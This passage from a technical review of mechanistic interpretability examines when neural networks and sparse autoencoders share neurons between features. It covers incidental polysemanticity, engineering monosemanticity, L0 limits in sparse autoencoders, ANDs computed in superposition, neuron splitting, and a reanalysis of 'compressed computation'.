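To test this, the researchers trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The number of shared neurons followed the formula, and the factor of 1/4 was fairly accurate. The table below shows the formula's predictions for 256 features. The last column treats collisions as independent.

| Neurons | Expected shared neurons | Features that share | Chance of no sharing |
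|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 64 | 50% | almost 0 |
| 1,024 | 16 | 12% | almost 0 |
| 4,096 | 4 | 3% | 2% |
| 16,384 | 1 | 0.8% | 37% |
| 65,536 | 0.25 | 0.2% | 78% |

A different count also gives 64 shared neurons, which supports counting pairs even though three or more features will often start on the same one of the 256 neurons. Each neuron has one place for a positive weight and one for a negative weight, and two features cannot keep the same place. If the 256 features end up in random places out of 512, each place is filled with probability 1/2, and both of a neuron's places are filled with probability of about 1/4. This gives 64 shared neurons and leaves another 64 with no feature.

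Doubling the width halves the expected number of shared neurons. A layer with 256 neurons has enough for each feature to have its own, but it would need about 23,500 for an even chance that none are shared. For this reason, *Incidental polysemanticity* describes extra width as an unrealistic solution. It suggests duplicating a shared neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their incoming weights and training further, in the hope that each copy will keep one feature. If the noise determines which copy each feature ends up on, this would separate the features only about half the time, so it might take several attempts.

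### How far the result extends

One commenter on the report objected that the result probably depends on features never occurring together, and predicted that sharing would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if they often did. The researchers agreed that the assumption matters but thought it fairly realistic, because most unrelated features rarely occur together. They had not tested other frequencies.

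Features on opposite sides of a neuron cancel when both are present, so sharing would increase the network's error. The penalty could still keep them on the same neuron. To move a feature off a shared neuron, training has to grow a weight on another neuron from zero. While that weight is small, the penalty grows in proportion to it but the benefit grows only with its square, so training pushes it back to zero. Features that occur together would probably have to separate early, before their other weights disappear.

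The model is also unusual because it is trained with an L1 penalty on activity. Its hidden neurons can represent a second feature with negative activity, which neurons with a ReLU could not do. The researchers suggest that other parts of a network, such as its activation functions, might also concentrate features on single neurons. They also suggest that two features could share a neuron harmlessly if the context showed which was present.

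Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the neurons' activity can also produce incidental polysemanticity, though not every kind of noise could do so in this model. Equal and independent Gaussian noise on every neuron has the same distribution in all directions, so it does not push features to line up with neurons. Noise that randomly adds or subtracts a fixed amount at each neuron can favour one arrangement over another, as the penalty does. This is because a feature on one neuron always gets an error of that size, whereas for a feature spread over many neurons the errors sometimes cancel and sometimes add up.

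### Networks with the same loss and different neurons

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, showed that the way a network is trained can matter as much as its width. They used a fixed random projection to compress 512 features, each present in one input in 64, into 64 dimensions, so the features overlapped in the network's input. The network had to recover all 512 features using one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. In most experiments this layer had 1,024 neurons, twice the number of features.

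The researchers presented the features one at a time and called a neuron monosemantic if one feature accounted for more than 99.9 percent of its total response. Networks trained at different learning rates (the size of the steps by which training adjusts the weights) reached almost the same loss but had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At low learning rates, many neurons responded to most of the features, and the researchers could not work out what they did. At the highest rate, 503 features had one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the remaining four had neurons that narrowly missed the threshold.

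The highly polysemantic networks did not need to be that way, because an equally good, less polysemantic solution of the same size existed. Training had settled in a different minimum of the loss. Jermyn and colleagues weakly believe that these minima are separate, because networks would otherwise have drifted from one to another late in training.

The birthday estimate fails here. For 512 features and 1,024 neurons, $n^2/4m$ is 64, but in the best network every feature had a neuron almost entirely to itself. This is probably because the neurons have ReLUs, which rule out opposite pairs on one neuron, and because an average input contains eight features, so confusing them would add a lot of error.

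The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, while the polysemantic ones had positive biases. As in Case 1, a negative bias helps remove interference. In one network, a monosemantic neuron responded only when its feature's value was above about 0.4. A second neuron for the same feature was not redundant, because it let the network follow strong values more closely.

Jermyn and colleagues used this to steer training. They started all biases near −1, so that no neuron was active, then let them decay slowly towards zero. As neurons began to respond, ordinary training took over, and they switched the decay off halfway through training. Networks trained this way were highly monosemantic at every learning rate, with no increase in loss. The best network trained with an L1 penalty on activity was about as monosemantic, which fits the idea that such a penalty removes more mixing than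 it creates.

The method was less reliable when the network had to output the absolute value of each feature. On this task, a negative starting bias worked only with a high learning rate or a slow decay, and more monosemantic networks had lower loss. The finding that more and less monosemantic networks have equal loss therefore applies to recovering features and may not hold for other computations.

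Even the most monosemantic networks kept some polysemantic neurons. There were 33 when the input had 32 dimensions, 65 when it had 64, and 130 when it had 128. Together they added a little to every output, roughly in proportion to the apparent strength of the corresponding feature, because even a weak signal might be real. This is one linear operation on the whole input, and it needs about as many neurons as the input has dimensions. Although these neurons responded to many unrelated features, they are better described as parts of a shared algorithm than as the result of chance or a shortage of neurons.

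### Extra neurons, rare features and random connections

Adding neurons reduced the loss until there were about as many neurons as features. After that the loss hardly changed, but the number of monosemantic neurons kept rising. Jermyn and colleagues also compared networks whose biases started near zero with networks whose biases started negative, which were more monosemantic. With 128 neurons or fewer, the two kinds had the same loss. With 256 to 512, the more monosemantic networks did slightly worse, and with more than 512 they did better. This suggests that sharing is useful when neurons are scarce, though even then many neurons could become monosemantic with little increase in loss.

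Neurons became more polysemantic as features became more common, the reverse of Case 1, where common features had their own neurons and rare ones shared. The transition began when each feature was present in about one input in 32, and almost no neurons were still monosemantic when an average input contained about 128 features, twice the number of input dimensions. The effect reversed because the network in Case 1 could drop features to avoid interference, whereas here the projection had already mixed all 512 features before they reached the neurons. When too many are present at once, a neuron can no longer separate its own feature from interference.

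Since wider layers had more monosemantic neurons, Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce the computation that wide layers need by removing connections. They chose at random which connections each layer would have and kept them fixed throughout training. Even modest sparsity raised the loss significantly, and narrower layers with all their connections performed better for the same amount of computation. This is a severe test of sparsity because training cannot choose to keep the useful connections. The result is evidence against fixed random sparsity, but it provides little evidence about methods that learn which weights to keep.

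### Too few active units in a sparse autoencoder

Sparse autoencoders can mix features too. Each unit has its own learned direction, and the designers limit how many units may be active per input on average. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found that units mix features if this limit is too low, even when there are enough units for every feature. They call the number of active units L0, a name that elsewhere refers to the number of nonzero weights.

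Their smallest experiment had five features at right angles to one another in 20 dimensions. Each was present in 40 percent of inputs, so inputs contained two features on average. The first feature tended to occur with each of the other four. With a limit of two active units per input on average, the autoencoder recovered every feature. The researchers then started an autoencoder at this correct solution and lowered the limit to 1.8. Training moved it away from the solution, and the units for the other four features each took on part of the first. When the researchers instead made the first feature tend to be absent when the others were present, those units took on a negative amount of it.

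Chanin and Garriga-Alonso explain the mixing with an example of two perpendicular features and an autoencoder with two units, only one of which can be active at a time. The first feature occurs alone in 40 percent of inputs and together with the second in another 40 percent. Each feature has the value 1 whenever it occurs. If each unit matches one feature, the autoencoder loses a feature whenever both occur, so the average squared error is 0.4. Mixing the features in one unit reduces this error. If the first unit points between the two features, in the proportions 0.6 to 0.4, its error is 0.308 when the first feature is alone and 0.077 when both are present, or 0.154 on average. The error disappears completely if one unit matches the first feature and the other matches the combination of both.

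More generally, suppose that some inputs contain more features than the limit allows. Tilting an active unit slightly towards an excluded feature reduces the error on those inputs in proportion to the tilt, while the error it adds on other inputs grows only with the square of the tilt. A small enough tilt therefore lowers the total error, so the correct solution is not even a local minimum.

This proof requires only that features sometimes occur together, and *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) likewise attributes mixing to co-occurrence rather than correlation. But in the five-feature experiment, uncorrelated features did not mix. The results probably differ because the proof leaves out biases. A bias can supply the average value of an excluded feature, and a unit can improve on that average only if its own activity is correlated with the feature.

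In a larger experiment with 50 features, 50 units and 11 features present on average, a limit of five affected every unit. The trained autoencoder had an error of 2.73, while one with the correct directions and the same limit had an error of 4.88. Researchers who judge autoencoders by their reconstruction error would therefore reject the correct one. Raising the limit from two to 11 during training left many units wrong, but lowering it from 20 to 11 let the autoencoder recover the features. A limit that stayed too high also caused some mixing, though many units were still correct.

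*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes a related problem in which autoencoders with fewer units than features also merge correlated features. The cause there is too few units, as in Case 1, whereas the 50-unit autoencoder had a unit for every feature but its limit on how many could be active at once was too low.

The evidence from language models is less direct, because nobody knows their true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained autoencoders with 32,768 units on two small models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. In the layers they report, the units' directions overlapped much more when the limit on active units fell below about 200, and units predicted labelled properties of the text best when the limit was near 200. Many published autoencoders allow fewer than 100 active units, so some of their mixed units may come from the autoencoder rather than the model.

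### From "polysemantic" to "too small"

A network can have polysemantic neurons even when it has enough neurons for its features. In a real network, we can't check whether there are enough by comparing the two numbers, because the number of features is unknown. Instead, we can train another network of the same size in a different way. If it performs as well with fewer polysemantic neurons, as in the experiments of Jermyn and colleagues, then the original did not need so much sharing. Failing to find such a network is weaker evidence of a shortage, because a better training method might still produce one.

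Making the network wider is not a conclusive test of why neurons share features, because sharing should decline with width whether it comes from a shortage of neurons or from chance. We also don't know how many features there are, so we can't tell how wide the network must be for the shortage to end. Wider networks may also need longer training before their neurons become monosemantic.

Retraining the network from new random weights can help show whether two features share a neuron by chance. In Lecomte and colleagues' model with 1,024 neurons, a particular pair of features has only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of sharing a neuron. If the same pair shares a neuron in run after run, something other than chance is the cause. The features may be correlated, or they may have a property in common that the observer overlooked. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) gives a simple example, in which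 a neuron seems to respond to several concepts because the same word expresses them all. A wider layer might not separate those responses, because the neuron may be detecting the word itself.

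## Case 3: logic tasks with a fixed number of connections

Widening a layer normally adds weights as well as neurons, so an improvement could come from either. A limit on the number of neurons still allows dense connections between them, while a limit on the number of nonzero weights and biases still allows many neurons. Logic tasks help to separate the effects of neurons and weights because we know exactly what the network has to compute and can work out how many of each a solution needs.

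The AND of two on/off inputs is 1 if both are on and 0 otherwise. A single ReLU neuron can compute it with two weights of 1 and a bias of −1, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ is 1 only when both inputs are 1. A network that computes many ANDs this way needs one neuron for each AND, and none of its neurons is polysemantic.

### How many ANDs a network can compute

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, derived a lower limit on the number of parameters by counting tasks. Suppose a network's layout is fixed and only its parameters change between tasks. Each task is an ordered list of $d'$ ANDs, which the network must output in that order. With four inputs there are six possible pairs, so there are 6 × 5 = 30 ordered lists of two ANDs. Different lists need different parameters, because the same parameters always give the same outputs. Four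 bits allow only 16 settings, so the parameters must take up at least five bits.

Even a fixed set of $d'$ ANDs has $d'!$ possible orders, so the parameters need at least $\log_2(d'!)$ bits to distinguish them, which grows like $d' \log d'$. For 1,000 ANDs this is about 8,530 bits. A layer with $m$ inputs and $m$ neurons has $m^2$ weights. If the number of layers and the number of bits per weight are fixed, the width must grow at least as fast as $\sqrt{d' \log d'}$. With a single layer of 8-bit weights, 1,000 ANDs need a width of at least 33, and a million need about 1,520.

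Storing the answers takes much less width than computing them. If only a few of them are 1 at a time, a width proportional to $\log d'$ is enough, because the number of almost perpendicular directions in a layer grows exponentially with its width. Doubling a layer's width roughly squares the number of sparse features it can store, but only about quadruples the largest number of ANDs that this argument allows it to compute.

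A similar limit applies even if the network is allowed some mistakes. If a network may be wrong on up to 10 percent of a set of test inputs, two tasks whose answers differ on more than 20 percent of that set cannot use the same parameters. Adler and Shavit showed that enough tasks differ by this much to give a bound of the same order.

The limit applies to a family of tasks, and a particular task may need far less. A network that only computes the ANDs of neighbouring inputs, in order, could have weights that follow a simple rule. The bound is also weaker if the outputs can be in any order, especially when the list contains a large share of all possible pairs. Adler and Shavit suggest that their result limits how far people can compress a model, but Shi and colleagues point out that this would require showing that the model's task meets the bound's assumptions.

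The bound on width follows from the bound on parameters, because $m$ neurons can have only a limited number of weights. A wider layer with the same number of nonzero weights would also satisfy the parameter bound. The positions of those weights can carry some of the necessary information. In the earlier example of one million nonzero weights between two layers of 10,000 neurons, the choice of positions could hold about 8 million bits, or eight bits per nonzero weight.

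Adler and Shavit also designed a network that comes close to the limit. It computes any ordered list of $d'$ ANDs with a width of about $\sqrt{d'} \log d'$ and about $d' \log^2 d'$ parameters, if at most two inputs are present at once. Allowing more inputs multiplies the width by a factor that grows exponentially with their number.

### Sharing neurons between ANDs

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a single fixed task, computing the AND of every pair of inputs. Each neuron in the network reads a random subset of the inputs, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so it fires when at least two of its inputs are present. A later layer recovers the AND of a particular pair by averaging the outputs of all the neurons that read both inputs.

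A small version has seven neurons and seven inputs, which form 21 pairs. The subsets below are chosen, rather than drawn at random, so that exactly two neurons read each pair.

| Neuron | Inputs it reads | Activation: 1 and 2 present | Activation: 1, 2 and 4 present |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 5, 6, 7 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1, 4, 6, 7 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1, 2, 5, 7 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1, 2, 3, 6 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 2, 3, 4, 7 | 0 | 1 |
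| F | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 0 | 1 |
| G | 2, 4, 5, 6 | 0 | 1 |

When inputs 1 and 2 are present, neurons C and D both fire, and the AND of 1 and 2 correctly reads as 1. The AND of 5 and 7 is read as the average of A and C, which is 1/2 even though neither input is present. Ten of the 21 ANDs have a false alarm of this size and another ten read as 0. A later neuron with a threshold of 3/4 can remove all the false alarms, so seven neurons are enough for 21 ANDs when at most two inputs are present.

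This fails with three inputs. When inputs 1, 2 and 4 are present, B fires because of 1 and 4, and C fires because of 1 and 2. The AND of 1 and 7 is computed as the average of B and C, so it reads as 1 even though input 7 is absent. The AND of 1 and 2 also reads as 1, so no threshold can separate the true answer from the false one.

A larger network makes false alarms weaker by averaging over more neurons. Suppose a network has 1,000 inputs and 10,000 neurons, and each neuron reads each input with probability 0.1. Any pair of inputs then shares about 100 neurons, but only about ten of these read any particular third input. The table shows the average reading for a pair when both, one or neither of its inputs are present.

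| Inputs present in total | Both present | One present | Neither present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.09 |
| 11 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.41 |

When up to five inputs are present, a threshold of about 0.7 separates true from false on average. When 11 are present, a false alarm is as strong as a true answer would be with only two inputs present. The method therefore depends on feature sparsity. Readings vary around these averages because some pairs happen to share more neurons with a third input than others do.

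This network computes 499,500 ANDs with 10,000 neurons, 98 percent fewer than if each AND had its own neuron. But it has about a million input weights, almost the same number as a network with one neuron per AND, which needs two for each. If a later layer reads every AND, it needs about 100 weights for each, or 50 million in total, compared with half a million in the network with one neuron per AND. Sharing neurons therefore makes sense here if neurons are scarce and weights are plentiful, but if the total number of parameters is limited, it would be better to give each AND its own neuron.

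Hänni and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of present inputs and a fixed error, the necessary width grows only as a power of the logarithm of the total number of inputs. This does not contradict Adler and Shavit, because computing all pairs is a single task, not a family of tasks. The result is more useful in theory than in practice because, as Shi and colleagues note, the power is the eighth, which gives a factor of about 25 billion for a million inputs. If the inputs are in superposition, the width has to grow roughly as the square root of their number.

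Hänni and colleagues also proved that the AND of any two inputs can be read from a wide enough untrained layer with random weights. The readout adds the activations of neurons whose weights from the two inputs have the same sign and subtracts the activations of the others. Being able to read an AND from a trained layer is therefore little evidence that the network learned to compute it or that later layers use it.

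### What training finds when weights are plentiful

In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained small networks to compute the AND of every pair of inputs. The main experiments used 100 inputs, with three active at a time, and 1,000 neurons to compute 4,950 ANDs. A second layer read out the answers through about 10 million weights, so the network was short of neurons but not of parameters.

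After training, every neuron was connected to every input, unlike in the sparse arrangement of Hänni and colleagues. Each neuron's weights took one of two values, typically 0.1 for about three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest, in no apparent pattern. For any pair of inputs, the two possible weights divide the neurons into four groups. The table shows Newgas's example with a bias of 0.05, ignoring the other inputs.

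| Weights from the pair | Neither present | First only | Second only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 and −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.25 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| both −0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the first and last rows, subtracting the two middle ones and multiplying by 4 gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is the AND. The same neurons fall into different groups for a different pair of inputs, so every neuron contributes to every output. The other inputs add noise, but averaging over the many neurons in each group reduces it.

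Newgas estimates that the variance of this noise is inversely proportional to the number of neurons. In the sparse arrangement it falls more slowly, as one over the square root of that number, because each AND uses a small share of the neurons. The dense arrangement is more sensitive to the number of inputs present. When ten or more inputs were present at once, training began to find worse solutions, especially in layers with no more neurons than inputs. In some of these solutions, the output for a pair of inputs was 0.4 times the number of those two inputs that were present.

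The neurons stayed just as polysemantic when the layer had 4,950 of them, one for each AND, so a shortage of neurons did not cause the sharing in that network. Extra neurons made every output more accurate, and the network could use them all because its connections were not limited. Newgas also used some weight decay, which favours spreading a computation over many weights, because ten weights of 0.1 have the same sum as one weight of 1 but a tenth of the sum of squares.

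*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) reports a less extreme kind of sharing in a network with 16 inputs and 16 neurons. Its task was to determine whether at least one of eight ANDs was true, and each input belonged to only one AND. Neuron 4 responded to four of the eight ANDs.

The researchers traced how the network cancelled false signals. Inputs 3 and 11 formed one of the ANDs, and both had positive weights to the same six neurons. Inputs 3 and 4 belonged to different ANDs but shared two of these neurons, so together they produced a weak false signal. Another neuron, with positive weights from inputs 3 and 4 and a negative weight to the output, cancelled this signal. Its weight from input 11 was negative, so it had little effect when inputs 3 and 11 were both present.

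This network had twice as many neurons as ANDs, so each AND could have had its own neurons. Adler and colleagues hypothesise that the ANDs shared neurons because there are many more solutions with overlapping sets of neurons than with separate ones, so training is more likely to reach an overlapping one. This resembles the incidental polysemanticity of Case 2, where the random starting weights determined which features shared a neuron.

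Another experiment used networks with 16, 32 or 64 neurons, trained on clauses that were each the AND of four inputs. Errors on the training data began when the number of clauses reached the number of neurons. The limit may have been the number of parameters rather than the number of neurons, because each extra neuron also added 32 input weights and an output weight.

### Splitting neurons without adding weights

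Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, increased the number of neurons while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed. They trained a small dense network, in which every neuron received every input. They then replaced each neuron with two or four new ones and divided its inputs among them without overlap.

One of their networks had 32 inputs, eight neurons and one output, which makes 256 input weights and eight output weights, or 264 in total. Splitting each neuron in two gives 16 neurons with 16 inputs each. There are still 256 input weights but 16 output weights, so the method removes the eight smallest weights to get back to 264. These totals leave out the biases, which double from eight to 16. The researchers then trained both the split network and the original for the same additional time.

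The task was again to say whether at least one clause was true. Each clause was the AND of four inputs, and no input belonged to more than one clause. Half of the examples were true, so guessing would give 50 percent accuracy. With eight clauses and eight neurons, the dense network reached 78.7 percent. Splitting every neuron in two at random raised accuracy to 88.7 percent. When the split kept the four inputs of each clause together, accuracy reached 99.4 percent.

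The random split is the fairer test of what extra neurons can do, because the clause-based split uses information about the task that the dense network was not given. The clause-based split encodes part of the answer in the positions of the new network's connections.

In further experiments with eight clauses, the relative gain was largest when the network had few neurons. With eight neurons, the gain grew with the number of clauses up to about 16, then levelled off. This is roughly what one would expect if clauses competed for neurons.

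But the gain persisted in some networks with plenty of neurons. In a version with a trainable layer before the neurons, random splitting raised accuracy from 80.2 to 85.7 percent with eight neurons, and from 91.6 to 94.4 percent with 32, which was already four neurons for each clause.

Kong and colleagues measured interference using total feature capacity, as defined in Case 1, and the average cosine similarity between the neurons' weight vectors. Cosine similarity is 0 for perpendicular vectors and 1 for vectors that point the same way. For networks that started with eight neurons and had 32 inputs, random splitting increased total capacity from 3.9 to 6.8 and reduced average similarity from 0.29 to 0.17. Across networks of different widths, accuracy tended to improve more when these measures changed more.

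Both measures would probably improve even if splitting did nothing to separate the clauses. Total capacity can't exceed the number of neurons, so adding neurons raises the maximum. With 128 inputs, the dense networks had a total capacity of 7.7, already close to their maximum of 8. New neurons split from the same original share no inputs, so their weight vectors are perpendicular before any further training.

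A more direct measure was the share of connections that at least two clauses used. The clause-based split generally lowered this share, but Kong and colleagues say the difference from the dense network was not extreme in every configuration.

### Image classifiers

Kong and colleagues then applied the method to images. In most experiments, CLIP, an existing image model, turned each picture into a list of numbers, and the researchers trained only a small classifier on those numbers. For FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the classifier read the pixels directly. The table shows accuracy in percent and the number of neurons before splitting.

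| Images | Neurons | Dense | Random split |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, 10 classes | 3 | 63.5 | 79.8 |
| | 10 | 85.2 | 86.1 |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 4 | 32.7 | 51.3 |
| | 16 | 69.7 | 72.8 |
| | 128 | 79.2 | 79.3 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 3 | 38.5 | 60.3 |
| | 16 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes, five layers | 6 | 13.0 | 13.9 |
| | 16 | 46.9 | 47.0 |

The gain is large in extremely narrow layers and almost disappears in wider ones. At 32 neurons on CIFAR-100, a network split four ways did about as well as a dense one with 1.2 times as many weights. Grouping inputs that the dense network treated similarly worked no better in these experiments than splitting them at random.

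The width at which the gain disappears depends on the task. With ten neurons, random splitting added 0.8 percentage points when the classifier distinguished 40 of the CIFAR-100 classes, and 5.9 points with all 100. With 25 neurons, the gains were 0.2 and 0.9 points. The gain seems to depend on the number of neurons relative to the demands of the task, which fits an explanation based on a shortage of neurons.

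But such a shortage can reduce accuracy even if the neurons are not polysemantic, and splitting them would still help. A classifier with four neurons has to calculate 100 class scores from four numbers. Splitting each neuron into four gives it 16 numbers, so it can produce combinations of scores that were previously impossible.

### Fewer collisions or easier training

Kong and colleagues attribute the gain to a drop in what they call collisions. Two clauses collide at a neuron if the neuron is connected to every input of both. In a dense network, every pair of clauses collides at every neuron, so eight clauses (28 pairs) and eight neurons give 28 × 8 = 224 collisions. If each neuron is split into $\alpha$ neurons and each clause has $k$ inputs, choosing the connections at random multiplies the expected number of collisions by about $\alpha^{-(2k-1)}$. For a two-way split and clauses of four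 inputs, this factor is 1/128, which leaves fewer than two collisions on average.

The definition counts everything a neuron could respond to, whether or not it does. The dense network could have avoided harmful collisions by setting the unwanted weights to zero, and it had enough neurons and weights to solve the eight-clause task perfectly. In the training data, a present input had a value between 3 and 3.5, and an absent one between 0 and 0.5. The four inputs of a true clause therefore add up to at least 12, and those of a false clause to at most 11. A neuron with weights of 1 from the four inputs and a bias of −11.5 responds only when its clause is true. Eight such neurons solve the task with 32 of the 256 available input weights.

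The dense network reached 78.7 percent because training failed to find this solution. In this example, easier training explains the gain better than a lack of room does. Kong and colleagues' theory is compatible with this explanation, since they treat collisions as a sign of how hard the training problem is. They argue that a neuron with connections from several clauses receives conflicting updates, and that removing some of those connections reduces the conflict. Fewer collisions may make training easier, but they are not evidence that the original network was too small.

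Random splitting also tends to separate a clause's inputs, which makes its success more surprising. A single neuron can detect a whole clause only if it reads all four inputs. After a two-way split, a given neuron does so with a probability of about 1/16, so each clause has a chance of about $(15/16)^{16}$, or 36 percent, of having no such neuron among the 16. That leaves about three of the eight clauses without one on average. Kong and colleagues' guarantee that every clause has a suitable neuron would require about 40 original neurons to hold with 95 percent probability. Accuracy still rose by ten points, perhaps because several neurons together can detect a clause that none of them reads completely.

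The experiments that trained an image network and its classifier together on CIFAR-100 give stronger evidence of training problems. When the image network passed 256 numbers to a classifier with 16 neurons, dense training reached 48.0 percent accuracy. With 512 numbers it reached only 13.8 percent, although the larger network could have ignored half of them and done just as well. After random splitting, the two versions reached 50.9 and 50.0 percent. Some of the narrowest dense classifiers scored exactly 1.0 percent, the accuracy of guessing among 100 classes. The very large gains from splitting over these baselines mostly reflect recovery from failed training.

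Kong and colleagues also tested whether the new neurons need separate inputs. In a control experiment on the CLIP version of CIFAR-100, they gave each new neuron the usual number of connections but chose them independently, so neurons from the same original neuron could share inputs.

| Neurons before splitting | Dense | Overlapping inputs | Separate inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.7 | 51.0 | 50.9 |
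| 8 | 57.8 | 64.8 | 65.8 |
| 16 | 69.7 | 71.8 | 72.8 |
| 32 | 76.4 | 76.0 | 77.1 |
| 64 | 78.6 | 78.1 | 78.8 |

At most of these widths, separating the inputs adds about a point, which turns a small loss into a small gain in networks with 32 or more neurons. In the narrowest networks, though, overlapping inputs give all or most of the gain. The researchers' conclusion that the separation of inputs is what matters therefore seems true only of the wider networks. The control is not evidence against the collision theory itself, because the calculation above also assumes independently chosen connections.

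Another control makes it unlikely that random masking helps just by making the network less dependent on particular weights. A network trained with a new random set of connections at every step, and tested with all its connections, was slightly less accurate than the dense network at every width.

*Are wider nets better given the same number of parameters?* (Golubeva, Neyshabur and Gur-Ari, 2020) found that width can help in much larger networks too. The researchers widened ResNet-18, an image classifier, while keeping it at 11.7 million weights. They chose the connections at random before training and kept them fixed. On ImageNet with 1,000 classes, accuracy rose from 68.0 percent at the original width to 70.7 percent at nearly three times that width. A dense network of the same width reached 70.9 percent with 90.7 million weights. At four times the original width, the sparse network did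 slightly worse and its training accuracy also fell, which suggests that it had become too sparse to train well.

Random sparsity had the opposite effect in Jermyn and colleagues' experiments (Case 2). The tasks may explain the difference. The network in Case 2 had to separate features mixed across all of its inputs, so each missing connection removed information that a neuron could have used to reduce interference. Neighbouring parts of an image contain much of the same information, so a neuron loses less information when some of its connections are removed.

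Golubeva and colleagues explain the benefit of width using a network's kernel rather than its features. The kernel describes how similar the network's outputs tend to be for each pair of inputs before training, when its weights are random. In a simplified model, they found that sparse networks performed better when their kernels were closer to that of an infinitely wide network. They also found that width helped networks with no ReLUs, so the benefit can't come only from having more nonlinear units. But the smallest of these networks had five neurons for ten classes, so part of the gain from widening it may have come from having more numbers from which to calculate the class scores.

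## Case 4: one hundred functions through fifty neurons

Some of the networks in Case 3 computed more functions than they had neurons. In 2025 another network seemed to do the same with a simpler function, and researchers needed two more papers and about eighteen months to work out what it had learned. What the network learned depended less on the number of neurons than on how the researchers had produced the target outputs and how the loss measured errors.

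Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) built this network in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* to test parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into separate mechanisms. The network has 100 inputs and one layer of 50 ReLU neurons. Each input is usually zero and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. The target for output $i$ is $x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$. A residual connection adds the layer's input to its output, which supplies $x_i$, so the neurons should only have to supply the ReLU terms.

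A fixed random embedding gives each input its own unit vector in a 1,000-dimensional space. The neurons read from this space and write to it, and the network reads each output along the vector of the corresponding input.

One neuron can compute one ReLU exactly, so an obvious solution is to give 50 inputs a neuron each and ignore the other 50. When an ignored input is present, it is positive half the time, and its square averages 1/3, so the mean squared error is 1/6. Averaged over all 100 inputs, the error is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network's error was lower, at about 0.06. The network also did not appear to favour half of the inputs, since several neurons contributed to each output.

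Braun and colleagues concluded that the network computed 100 functions with 50 neurons. But they suspected that its solution depended less on feature sparsity than superposition should, and they called it "compressed computation" to distinguish it from superposition.

### An extra term in the targets

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the embedding. Stefan Heimersheim is an author of this paper, the original and the sequel described below, so the correction came partly from the original team.

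Let $E$ be the matrix whose 100 columns are the embedding directions, and let $N(x)$ be what the neurons add to the outputs. The network's output is

$$E^\top E\,x + N(x).$$

If the directions were perpendicular, $E^\top E$ would be the identity matrix $I$, and the residual connection would deliver $x$ exactly. Random directions overlap slightly, so it delivers $x - Mx$ instead, where $M = I - E^\top E$. The neurons have to make up the difference between this and the target:

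$$x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - (x - Mx) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx.$$

The diagonal of $M$ is zero because every direction has length 1. Each other entry is the negative of the overlap between two directions. These entries are typically about 0.03 in size, because the dot product of two random directions in 1,000 dimensions has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{1000}$.

A plain layer with no embedding and no residual connection faces the same task if its target is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx$. This let Bhagat and colleagues vary only $M$. They filled it with random numbers and trained networks with the standard deviation of those numbers set between 0 and 0.08. The loss fell until the standard deviation reached about 0.03, then rose. When $M$ was zero and the inputs were sparse, the network did no better than the solution that ignores half the inputs.

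The mixing might only have helped training find a good solution that would also work without it. To check, the researchers took a network trained with mixing and continued training it on targets without mixing. The loss immediately returned to the level of the obvious solution.

The best amount of mixing in the sweep is close to the amount in the original network. Braun and colleagues chose 1,000 dimensions because the network beat the obvious solution at that size, whereas smaller embeddings caused more interference and worse performance. In hindsight, they probably selected an amount of mixing that the network could use.

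Shi and colleagues point out that the curves in this reply come from single runs, with no error bars. The trend still seems convincing because it holds across many separately trained networks and agrees with the fine-tuning test. Another weakness is that the 0.083 baseline applies only to targets without mixing, and Bhagat and colleagues did not calculate how well the obvious solution would do on the mixed targets.

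### How mixing can lower the loss

An example with two inputs and one neuron shows how an extra term in the targets can make the task easier. Let both off-diagonal entries of $M$ equal a positive number $m$, and let only one input be present at a time. If the first input has value $x$, the targets are $(x, mx)$ when $x$ is positive and $(0, mx)$ when $x$ is negative. For the second input, the two targets swap places.

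If the neuron serves only the first input, it can match that input's positive targets exactly. The squared errors for both inputs and both signs then add up to $1 + 3m^2$, as a multiple of $x^2$. If the neuron instead adds the two inputs and sends $(1+m)/2$ times the result to both outputs, the total is

$$1 - 2m + 3m^2.$$

Without mixing, both totals are 1. As $m$ grows, the total for the shared neuron falls to 0.67 at $m = 1/3$, then rises back to 1 at $m = 2/3$. The sweep had the same shape. But the shared neuron sends the same number to both outputs instead of computing two separate ReLUs, and this happens to suit targets that mix the inputs.

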